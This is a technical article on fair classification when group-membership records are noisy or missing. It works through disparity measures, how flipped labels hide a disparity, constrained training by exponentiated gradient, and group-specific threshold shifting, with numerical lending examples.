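# Fair classification with imperfect group information: training constraints and threshold shifts

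## What group fairness requires, and when each method needs to know the group

A classifier is a rule that assigns people or things to categories using data about them. Lenders use classifiers to choose whom to lend to, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. Group fairness is a set of statistical requirements on classifiers. Each one requires some rate, such as the share of applicants a lender approves, to be equal or nearly equal across groups such as races or sexes. Nobody can check such a requirement, or build a classifier to meet it, without some information about who belongs to which group. In practice, records of group membership are often faulty and sometimes don't exist.

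A lender, for example, has features X for each applicant, such as income, credit history and loan size. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The decision Ŷ is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The lender usually bases this decision on a score R, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and approves when R is above a threshold t. The textbook chapter *Classification* derives the threshold from the costs of errors. The best threshold is one half if approving a bad applicant costs as much as refusing a good one, and higher if approving a bad applicant costs more.

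The protected attribute A is the applicant's true group, here 0 or 1. The recorded group Â is whatever the lender has on file.

Deleting the group from X does not make the decisions fair, because a classifier can reconstruct it from the remaining features. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. One such feature is a weak predictor of gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they predict it well. For this reason, the usual criteria apply to the decisions, regardless of which inputs went into them.

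### Three criteria

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equalized odds requires

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For y = 1, this condition compares true positive rates, which are the lender's approval rates among people who would repay. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the approval rates among people who would default. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1.

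Suppose 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails because the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They also object that it permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates match. The first objection depends on the quality of the outcome data, because any flaw in the outcome Y also affects a criterion that conditions on Y. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, mentions credit data that encode historical redlining (the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods).

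Another fairness measure compares repayment rates among each group's approved applicants, a disparity that *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) defines for lending. When the groups' overall repayment rates differ, equal repayment rates among approved applicants and equalized odds cannot both hold except in very restricted cases.

Exact equality is rare, so practitioners measure the disparity, which is the difference between the groups in the relevant rate, and set a tolerance τ, the largest disparity they will accept. Equalized odds compares two rates, so its disparity is the larger of the two differences. Some rules use ratios instead. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Differences and ratios can give very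 different results. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, point out that the difference can be small even when nobody in one group is selected. For example, approval rates of 0% and 5% differ by only five percentage points, but their ratio is zero.

### Two families of method

Constrained training, or in-processing, applies the fairness criterion while the model is being fitted. It minimizes errors while keeping the disparity within τ. In the loan example from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), each training record is a triple (X, A, Y). The constraint uses the group A during training, but the classifier takes only X as input. Ferrara credits this family of methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but describes it as tied to particular model types. That description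 doesn't hold in general, because Agarwal and colleagues' method treats the underlying learning algorithm as a black box and only needs to call it repeatedly, although the lender must still retrain the model.

Threshold shifting, or post-processing, adjusts the cut-offs applied to a model's scores without changing the trained model. If one cut-off yields a true positive rate of 90% in group 1 and 70% in group 0, the lender can lower the cut-off for group 0, or raise it for group 1, until the rates are equal. Equalized odds requires both true positive and false positive rates to match across groups, which may mean randomizing some decisions. Threshold shifting suits a lender that bought its score from a vendor and cannot change the underlying model.

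### Four moments at which the group may matter

The two families draw on group information at different times.

| Moment | Constrained training | Threshold shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Yes, for the training records | No |
| Fitting the thresholds | No such step | Yes, together with score and outcome |
| Deciding on a new person | Only if the rule is attribute-aware | Yes |
| Auditing the result | Yes | Yes |

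An attribute-aware rule uses the person's group as an input, and an attribute-blind rule does not. Constrained training can produce either, depending on whether the designer includes A among the features. If the designer leaves A out, the lender needs to know the groups of past applicants but not of new ones.

Classical threshold shifting needs the group both when fitting and at decision time. Hardt and colleagues fit it using the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, then apply it using each new person's score and group. Without the group at decision time, the lender must use one cut-off for everyone and can't adjust each group's rates separately. A common cut-off is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only if the score already does. Agarwal and colleagues list this dependence on the group as a drawback of post-processing, since the attribute may be unavailable at decision time.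 *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared seven conventional fair classifiers, of which the two post-processing methods had the group both in training and at decision time, and the other five had it only in training.

The quality of group information can also differ between training and decision time. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) study an employer that fits its rule on unreliable group data, perhaps from a third party, but can verify the group of each applicant it meets. A lender may have the reverse problem, with good group data in its historical sample but none for the current applicant.

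Auditing is the one stage at which every method needs group labels. Even for a blind rule, measuring disparity requires labels for at least some people. Tomar (2025) writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that an audit without them can no longer establish who benefited or who suffered harm. An audit that uses the same faulty records as training is also a weak check, because it repeats the error it should catch.

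### How the record goes wrong

The simplest fault is random error, such as a clerk ticking the wrong box, where the chance of a mistake depends at most on the person's true group. The flip rate is the probability that the recorded group Â differs from the true group A, and it can differ between groups. Celis and colleagues use a table of probabilities, one for each pair of true and recorded groups, and assume that each group's members are recorded correctly more than half the time.

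Other errors depend on the person or the outcome. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, mention survey respondents who hide their group for fear of discrimination. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) adds the example of people who give socially desirable answers about religion or sexual orientation. If the people with the most to fear hide their group most often, the errors are concentrated among them, and an overall flip rate no longer describes the errors' effect. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, make this precise for audits of medical algorithms in which the auditor has only an estimated probability that each patient belongs to a group. The distortion in a group's measured false negative rate depends on two averages that can't be computed without the true groups: the error in those probabilities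 among sick patients the algorithm missed, and the error among sick patients it caught.

Often the institution never asked people for their group, so someone estimates it from other data. A proxy is a variable, or a prediction made from other variables, that is used in place of the true group, such as a surname, a postcode, or a second classifier's prediction from a photograph. How much harm a proxy does depends on whether its errors are related to the decision. Awasthi and colleagues find it very plausible that the errors are unrelated when surnames are used to predict race and income is used to predict creditworthiness. Addresses are more troublesome because where people live is correlated with what they earn.

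Some errors in group records are deliberate. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) protects privacy with randomised response, which randomly replaces some people's true group with another before the lender receives it. The lender therefore cannot be certain of any individual's group. But these errors are the easiest kind to handle statistically, because whoever designed the mechanism knows the exact flip rate and the errors are independent of features and outcomes by construction.

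Finally, group information may be missing. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish information that is missing entirely, as when rules bar a creditor from collecting it, from information that is partly missing. They cite a figure that 14% of teenage users on Meta share complete profiles. People who leave the field blank are seldom a random sample. Lamy and colleagues observe that patients without a medical condition may readily say so, while some who have it don't answer.

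Some evidence suggests that missing some group labels does less harm than one might expect, at least to the choice of method. Tomar ran audits on US census survey data to pick the best of five candidate methods, hiding group labels from training and decisions in ten different patterns but keeping the true labels for evaluation. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different rows of data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and most institutions lack the true labels that the evaluation required. With no labels at all, the methods that depend on them became ordinary unconstrained training.

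### A disparity of 20 points that looks like 12

In this example, each group has 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a disparity of 20 percentage points. A random 20% of each group is then recorded as belonging to the other group.

| | Truly group 1 | Truly group 0 | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as group 1 | 800, of whom 480 approved | 200, of whom 80 approved | 560 of 1,000 | 56% |
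| Recorded as group 0 | 200, of whom 120 approved | 800, of whom 320 approved | 440 of 1,000 | 44% |

The measured disparity falls to 12 points, although no decision has changed, because each recorded group mixes members of the two true groups and this brings the rates closer together. A lender with a tolerance of 15 points would pass an audit based on these records but fail one based on the true groups. The four-fifths ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the 0.8 needed to pass.

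The general rule is short. Let α be the share of people recorded as group 1 who truly belong to group 0, and β the share of people recorded as group 0 who truly belong to group 1. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the true approval rates, the recorded ones are $(1-\alpha)r_1+\alpha r_0$ and $\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_0$. Subtracting gives the identity behind the main result of Lamy and colleagues:

$$\text{recorded disparity}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true disparity}$$

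Here α and β are both 0.2, so the factor is 0.6. If 50% of the group labels were flipped, the factor would be zero and any blind classifier would look perfectly fair.

α and β are shares of the recorded groups, and they equal the flip rates only because the example is symmetric. Make group 1 nine times as large as group 0, with 1,800 and 200 applicants, and keep the 20% flips. Of the 520 people now recorded as group 0, 360 belong to group 1. The factor falls to 0.28, and the 20 points look like 5.6. The same flip rate hides far more when one group is a small minority.

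The equal opportunity gap shrinks in the same way, but the shares are counted only among people who would repay. For two groups of 1,000 people each, where 80% of one and 50% of the other would repay, the factor is 0.58 instead of 0.6.

A disparity of exactly zero stays zero under this scaling. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, for randomised records, a blind rule satisfies exact parity between recorded groups if and only if it does so between true groups. The result covers only blind rules. When the decision uses Â, a person with a wrong record gets the other group's treatment, so a rule can satisfy parity between recorded groups but not between true groups.

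The shrinking also depends on the errors being random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a town with two neighbourhoods and 100 people of each race. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged one, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true disparity is 70% minus 30%, or 40 points. An auditor who infers race from neighbourhood misclassifies 30% of each group. Random errors at that rate would reduce the measured disparity to 16 points, but the auditor measures 100 points, because everyone approved is counted as advantaged and everyone refused as disadvantaged.

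## Training under fairness constraints

Agarwal and colleagues published the best-known general method of constrained training in 2018. They called it a reductions approach because it reduces constrained training to a series of ordinary training problems. We assume for now that the group records are correct, so that Â = A.

### The constraints

Let h be a classifier from a chosen family, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let err(h) be the share of people it misclassifies. The lender wants

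$$\min_h\ \mathrm{err}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M\mu(h)\le c$$

The vector μ(h) lists rates. For demographic parity, these are the approval rate $\mu_a$ in each group a and the overall approval rate $\mu_\star$. Each row of the matrix M subtracts one rate from another, and c caps the result. With two groups there are four rows, two for each group:

$$\mu_a(h)-\mu_\star(h)\le c\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_\star(h)-\mu_a(h)\le c$$

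Equalized odds needs eight rows, four for each outcome.

These constraints compare each group with the overall rate, so c is not the same as the tolerance τ defined earlier. Two groups can differ from each other by up to 2c, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods.

The method can handle any criterion of this linear form, as long as the classifier doesn't affect which people each rate is calculated over. This rules out equal repayment rates among approved applicants, because changing the classifier changes who is approved.

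### A game over prices

The next step puts a price $\lambda_k\ge 0$ on each constraint k and adds the priced violations to the error. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,(\gamma_k(Q)-c)$$

Here $\gamma_k(Q)$ is the left-hand side of constraint k. Q is a randomised classifier that, for each decision, draws one classifier from the family according to fixed probabilities.

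Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the solution as a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner picks Q to make L small. The auditor picks the prices to make L large, and the prices may add up to at most B. When Q violates a constraint, the auditor gains by raising its price, and at a high enough price the learner does better by giving up some accuracy. Each round has three steps:

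1. The auditor sets the prices from a running total $\theta_k$ for each constraint, using $\lambda_k=B\,e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j})$.
2. The learner trains the single classifier h that minimizes L at those prices.
3. The auditor adds $\eta\,(\gamma_k(h)-c)$ to each total, where η is a learning rate.

The totals rise for violated constraints and fall for the others. The multipliers grow exponentially with these totals, hence the name "exponentiated gradient". The 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers sum to less than B when no constraint is violated. The algorithm averages the classifiers from all rounds and stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from the averages.

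Step 2 is an ordinary training problem with weights. For demographic parity, let $\lambda_a$ be the net price for group a (the price on exceeding the overall rate minus the price on falling below it), and let $p_a$ be the group's share of the records. Approving a member of group a then carries a surcharge, which can be negative:

$$s_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'}$$

Refusing someone incurs a loss of 1 if they would have repaid, and approving someone incurs a loss of $s_a$, plus 1 if they would default. The learner labels each record with the decision that has the lower loss and weights the record by the difference between the two losses. Any training algorithm that accepts weights can then fit the classifier.

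The group enters only through the surcharge, which comes from the constraints. The error term uses just the features and the outcome.

Weighted by each group's share of the records, the surcharges also sum to zero: $p_1s_1+p_0s_0=0$. If group 0 makes up a tenth of the records, a surcharge of 0.1 on group 1 comes with a discount of 0.9 on group 0. An applicant from group 1 whom a clerk has wrongly recorded in group 0 also gets the 0.9 discount.

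### One round by hand

Suppose a lender has 100 past applicants, 50 in each group, and a single feature.

| Credit history | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 30, all repaid | 10, all repaid |
| Short | 5, none repaid | 20, of whom 10 repaid |
| Poor | 15, none repaid | 20, none repaid |

An attribute-blind classifier can only approve or refuse a whole row. This example uses c = 0.1, which allows a gap of 20 percentage points between these equal-sized groups, with B = 1 and η = 5.

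In round one, all four Lagrange multipliers are 0.2. They cancel out, so every record has weight 1. The learner therefore chooses the most accurate rule, which approves only records with long histories and makes 10 errors in 100. This rule approves 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, against 40% overall. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, which exceeds the allowed gap by 0.1, so the rule violates two of the four constraints.

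The auditor raises the prices of those two constraints to about 0.35 and lowers the other two to about 0.05. The net price is 0.3 for group 1 and −0.3 for group 0. Dividing by the groups' shares of one half gives surcharges of 0.6 and −0.6, which change the weights:

| Recorded group | Outcome | Weight in round one | Weight in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Defaulted | 1 | 1.6 |
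| 0 | Repaid | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | Defaulted | 1 | 0.4 |

Two people with the same history and outcome now have weights that differ by a factor of four, solely because their recorded groups differ. If the surcharge rose above 1, the labels would also change, and group 1's repayers would become examples of people to refuse.

The new weights change the decision on short histories, because the 10 repayers there now weigh 16 in total and the 15 defaulters weigh 12. The learner now approves applicants with either long or short histories, making 15 errors and approving 70% of one group and 60% of the other.

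Round three produces the second rule again. The average of the three rounds then gives the first rule a weight of one third and the second rule two thirds, with a gap of exactly 20 points and an error of 13.3%. If ν is 0.04, the algorithm stops here.

If 20% of the records in each group have the wrong group label, with the errors spread evenly over histories and outcomes, the first rule's recorded gap is 24 points instead of 40. The violation is then only 0.02, and the weights move only to 0.6 and 1.4. Among applicants with short histories, the repayers now weigh 12.4 and the defaulters 13.8, so the learner still refuses these applicants. Later rounds raise the penalties until the recorded gap is 20 points. By the scaling rule for random errors, the true gap is then 20 / 0.6, or about 33 points.

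### Why the classifier is randomised

With correct records, the lender has eight possible rules, one for each set of rows it might approve. The best single rule within the 20-point limit has an error of 15%, while the mixture meets the same limit with an error of 13.3%. Randomising also guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, which it may not have with single classifiers. The guarantee holds because the error and approval rates of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its members, which makes L linear in Q.

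Randomised mixtures can give different answers to applicants with identical files. In the example, someone with a short history has a two-in-three chance of approval. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns of this in its *Mitigations* documentation and gives users access to the underlying probabilities. Randomised mixtures are also poor at ranking people. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models trained by exponentiated gradient did much worse on AUC-ROC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones, than on accuracy.

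Lenders that want a fixed rule can use a grid search, which Agarwal and colleagues also proposed. The search trains one classifier for each of many surcharge settings and keeps the best. Under demographic parity the surcharges must balance, so the search varies one number for two groups and three for four groups. Equalized odds with four groups requires six, and Agarwal and colleagues considered both four-group searches too computationally demanding. In the 2018 tests, the fixed rules performed almost as well as the mixtures on new data, but *Where to Intervene* (2026) found that fixed rules reduced disparity negligibly when trained on synthetic records generated under a privacy guarantee. Exponentiated gradient gave consistent but modest improvements on the same data.

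### The guarantee, and how many records it needs

The algorithm controls rates in the training records, and the lender cares about future applicants. Agarwal and colleagues bound the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every classifier in the family at once, a group's approval rate in training differs from its true rate by at most

$$2R_{n_a}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{n_a}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_a}}$$

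where $n_a$ is the number of training records from group a. $R_{n_a}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit labels assigned by coin flips. It is larger for richer families and usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_a}$.

With 500 records from a group and δ = 5%, the last two terms alone add up to 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 50,000 records. These are worst-case figures, and real gaps are often much smaller. The fairness guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group, while the corresponding bound on error depends on the total number of records. For equalized odds, the relevant count is the size of an even smaller subset, such as the defaulters in group 0.

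The optimization can increase the constraint violation by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. A larger B shrinks this term, but the bound on the number of rounds grows with B². At B = 1 the term exceeds 1, so there is no useful guarantee, although the hand-worked example still met its constraint exactly. The bound on rounds is also loose. For that example, it is about 16,000 at a suitably small learning rate.

If the records are correct, the result is close to the most accurate randomised classifier in the family that satisfies the constraints, and its true disparity is close to the limit. Mozannar and colleagues consider the dependence on complexity a serious weakness, because a flexible model can satisfy the constraint on the training records and still be highly discriminatory when applied to new people. They therefore add a second step that adjusts the trained model's decisions.

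A lender can also estimate this risk directly. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, criticize the usual practice of reporting one fitted model with one fairness figure. They resample the data many times, refit the model on each resample and measure its fairness on people held out from training. The spread of the results shows how often the procedure would miss the required level.

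The lender cannot use the theorem or the resampling to detect wrong group records. If the lender replaces A with Â, the proof still holds, but the theorem then guarantees nearly equal rates between the recorded groups rather than the true groups. Correcting the constraint requires some knowledge of the records' error rates.

The group labels in the 2018 experiments were correct, as far as anyone knew. The experiments covered four data sets on income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, each with between 7,918 and 60,420 people. Most of the methods tested removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the reductions approach generally did as well as or better than the others, including threshold shifting. But the experiments included the group among the features so that every method could use it at decision time. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy an attribute-blind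 classifier would lose.

### An easier constraint, and what it loses

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, had earlier taken a simpler route. Approval rates are awkward to constrain directly because they move in jumps. A small change to the model does nothing to a group's rate until somebody crosses the decision boundary, and the resulting problem is non-convex, which makes the best solution hard to find. Zafar and colleagues replaced the rates with a covariance:

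$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(A_i-\bar A)\,d(x_i)\right|\le c$$

Here d(x) is the signed distance from the boundary, positive for approved applicants, and Ā is the average of A. The constraint limits how much group membership and distance vary together. It is convex for models such as logistic regression, so a single training run finds the optimum. Group membership appears only in the constraint, as in the reductions approach.

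The covariance constraint depends on how far people are from the decision boundary, while demographic parity depends only on how many are on each side. Suppose four members of group 1 have signed distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four members of group 0 have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero and the constraint holds. But if the lender approves everyone with a positive distance, it approves 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. Adding 2 to everyone's distance leaves group 1's approval rate at 75% and raises group 0's to 100%, which reverses the disparity while the covariance stays at zero.

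Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved in general that the constraint ignores the model's intercept, the constant that moves everyone's score up or down together. They also found that the constraint has little effect on complex models. On 1,000 training records from a census income data set, tightening it did not change the disparity of a flexible classifier, and helped only when they forced the model to be simple. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the constraint by moving a few people far from the boundary, which barely changes the approval rates. Zafar and colleagues had written that the link between covariance and the ratio of approval rates was "only empirically observed". In their experiments on income and bank-marketing data, lower covariance went with more equal rates.

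The covariance constraint takes little compute, but it gives no general guarantee about disparity, even when every record is correct. A lender that uses it therefore has to measure the actual rates afterwards.

### What is used now

Both ideas are still in use. The open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 both offer exponentiated gradient and grid search. AIF360's version of exponentiated gradient removes the protected attribute from the features by default. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies exponentiated gradient to a model that predicts whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the algorithm to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several fairness criteria at once. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) use a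 method related to the covariance constraint, penalizing the correlation between a logistic regression's predictions and group membership. They assume that nobody recorded group membership, so they estimate it from other features.

There is no settled method for training deep neural networks under fairness constraints. The reductions approach trains a complete model in every round, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared three recent algorithms that enforce constraints during a single training run. They knew of none with a convergence guarantee for networks in general. Because approval rates change in jumps as the model is adjusted, they instead constrained differences in average loss, the smooth error measure that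 training minimizes. Equal losses don't imply equal approval rates, so this substitution has the same weakness as the covariance.

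## Shifting thresholds by group when the records are right

Threshold shifting does not change the network, so it avoids the difficulty of training a large network under constraints. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose a cut-off for each group that makes the predictions fair with the least loss of accuracy, provided the group records are correct.

### Two curves and a common point

Each cut-off gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs for every cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the cut-off falls, the point moves from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner. If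 the score carries no information, the curve follows the diagonal.

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, so the two points must be at the same height. The lender can try each height, read off one cut-off per group, and keep the height with the lowest cost. If the score is continuous, the lender doesn't need to randomise.

Equalized odds is harder to meet because both groups must share a single point, and their curves may meet only at the two ends. A lender can solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs, which gives rates on the straight line between two points of the curve. Such mixtures can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal. The points available to both groups are those under both curves, so the best of them lie on whichever curve is lower. For the group with the higher curve, the lender approves everyone above the upper cut-off,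 refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability.

The lender therefore predicts no better for any group than for the one it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, because poor predictions for a group now cost the lender money, which it can recover by collecting better data on that group.

### When the model only answers yes or no

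Some vendors supply only a yes or a no, so the score R is either 1 or 0. The lender then has no cut-off to move, but can still overrule the vendor's answer at random. Let $p_{r,a}$ be the probability of approving a member of group a for whom the vendor's answer was r. With two answers and two groups, four such probabilities describe every rule the lender could build from the vendor's answer and the group.

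Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best four is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Awasthi and colleagues write it out in full. In the notation used here, the lender minimizes

$$\sum_{r,a}\big[P(Y=0,A=a,R=r)-P(Y=1,A=a,R=r)\big]\,p_{r,a}$$

subject to, for y = 0 and y = 1,

$$h_{y,1}\,p_{1,1}+(1-h_{y,1})\,p_{0,1}=h_{y,0}\,p_{1,0}+(1-h_{y,0})\,p_{0,0}$$

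Here $h_{y,a}$ is the share of people with outcome $y$ in group $a$ who get a yes from the vendor. The square bracket counts errors, so approving a defaulter adds one and approving a repayer removes one. The two constraints are the equalized-odds conditions. All the coefficients come from counts by group, so faulty group records would change the program itself.

Take 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 500 would repay. The vendor says yes to 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 1, and to 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0. Counted in people, the objective is

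$$-350\,p_{1,1}+350\,p_{0,1}-300\,p_{1,0}+300\,p_{0,0}$$

and the constraints are

$$0.9\,p_{1,1}+0.1\,p_{0,1}=0.7\,p_{1,0}+0.3\,p_{0,0}$$
$$0.2\,p_{1,1}+0.8\,p_{0,1}=0.1\,p_{1,0}+0.9\,p_{0,0}$$

Group 1 has the higher true positive rate, so suppose the lender overrules only some of that group's yeses and leaves its noes alone ($p_{0,1}=0$). Group 1's point on the ROC plot then moves along the line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.9). In group 0 the lender keeps every yes ($p_{1,0}=1$) and overrules some noes, so that group's point moves along the line from (0.1, 0.7) to (1, 1). The solution is where the lines cross, at a false positive rate of 0.16 and a true positive rate of 0.72.

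That crossing is the best common point. Repayers and defaulters are equally numerous here, so the lender should raise the false positive rate only while each extra point adds more than one point of true positive rate. Each extra point adds 4.5 points up to the crossing and only a third of a point beyond it. The solution is $p_{1,1}=0.8$ and $p_{0,0}=1/15$, which means the lender turns away a random fifth of group 1's yeses and approves one in fifteen of group 0's noes.

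| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 0 before | Group 0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, of 500 | 450 | 360 | 350 | 360 |
| Defaulters approved, of 500 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Errors, of 1,000 | 150 | 220 | 200 | 220 |

Equalized odds now holds exactly, but the overall error has risen from 17.5% to 22%, with increases in both groups. Ninety good applicants in group 1 lost their loans and ten in group 0 gained one, so the vendor's weak predictions hurt some applicants as well as the lender.

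Equal opportunity alone would give a slightly lower error, 21.4%, but the most accurate way to meet it is to refuse 100 more of group 1's repayers and change nothing for group 0. A full score would make both results less severe, because the lender could refuse the weakest of group 1's approved applicants instead of a random selection.

### What each criterion cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender that makes money on borrowers with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn by choosing cut-offs freely for each group.

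| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single cut-off for everyone costs the lender almost no profit, but under it black borrowers who wouldn't default qualify much less often than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, and the lender can't benefit from that extra accuracy. These figures illustrate the method but are a poor guide to actual profits, because "default" here means falling 90 days behind on any account. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, 18% of borrowers default in this sense, while only about 2% of new loans go bad.

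The method also doesn't account for why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. The first uses a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the group. The second uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between the groups. Many people would call only the first score discriminatory. But Hardt and colleagues constructed the two cases so that score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both, which means both lenders would calculate the same cut-offs.

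### Why a good enough score suffices

An obvious worry is that a model trained without regard to fairness may be the wrong starting point. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for one ideal score, it isn't. That score is the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's file, including the group:

$$R^*=P(Y=1\mid X,A)$$

Statisticians call it Bayes-optimal. The proof works by substitution. Suppose the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds uses every detail of an applicant's file. We can replace each applicant's file with that of a random person who has the same group and the same R\*, then apply the rule to the substitute. Among people who share a group and a value of R\*, the rest of the file doesn't help predict who will repay, so the swap leaves the error rate and each group's true and false positive rates unchanged. The new rule is therefore as good as the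 original, and it depends only on the score and the group.

Real scores only approximate R\*, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the cost of the approximation. For a score R, the best equalized-odds rule $\hat Y$ that the lender can build from R and the group satisfies

$$\text{loss}(\hat Y)\le \text{loss}(Y^*)+2\sqrt2\;d(R,R^*)$$

where $Y^*$ is the best equalized-odds rule of any kind. To find d, compare the shares of people whom R and R\* place above the same cut-off, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. The largest difference at any cut-off is d. If it is one percentage point, the lender gives up at most 2.8 points of accuracy. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

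Nobody knows R\* in practice, so a lender can't calculate d for its own score. The theorem also compares the result only with other rules that satisfy equalized odds, and the best of those may be much less accurate than the unconstrained model.

### A case where shifting fails badly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which correcting a model after training barely helps. In one, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, so 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay. A single feature X, also 0 or 1, matches the outcome for 80% of people, and its mistakes are unrelated to the group.

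When the group and X disagree, the group gives the correct prediction 69% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier therefore ignores X, approves all of group 1 and refuses all of group 0. Its error is 10%, but its true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Suppose the lender then tries to correct it with the four probabilities. The classifier's answer depends only on the group, so the lender can't use it to tell repayers from defaulters within a group. The lender can satisfy equalized odds only by approving the same share of both groups, which gives an error of 50%. Approving exactly the people with X = 1 would have satisfied equalized odds with an error of 20%.

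This example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about scores and the classifier here has discarded its score. The true probabilities of repayment are as follows.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

Given these, the lender could set a cut-off of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. It would then approve exactly the people with X = 1.

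A second example from Woodworth and colleagues is harder to dismiss. The model does produce a score, but it comes from a restricted family, such as linear models that can use only one feature. The best such model uses group membership, which predicts the outcome better than X does. Its score again has one value per group, so no choice of cut-offs can recover X. Every model trained on a finite data set comes from some restricted family, so the practical question is how often the restriction does this much damage.

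Woodworth and colleagues concluded that, in general, fairness has to be imposed during training. They proposed training under a fairness constraint on half of the records, then using the other half to fit the four probabilities. If the trained classifier has a disparity of α, removing it completely adds at most α to the error. (In the vendor example, removing a disparity of 20 points added 4.5 points to the error.) The second step also makes the fairness guarantee independent of the model's complexity. However, the first step has no efficient exact algorithm for almost every interesting family of classifiers.

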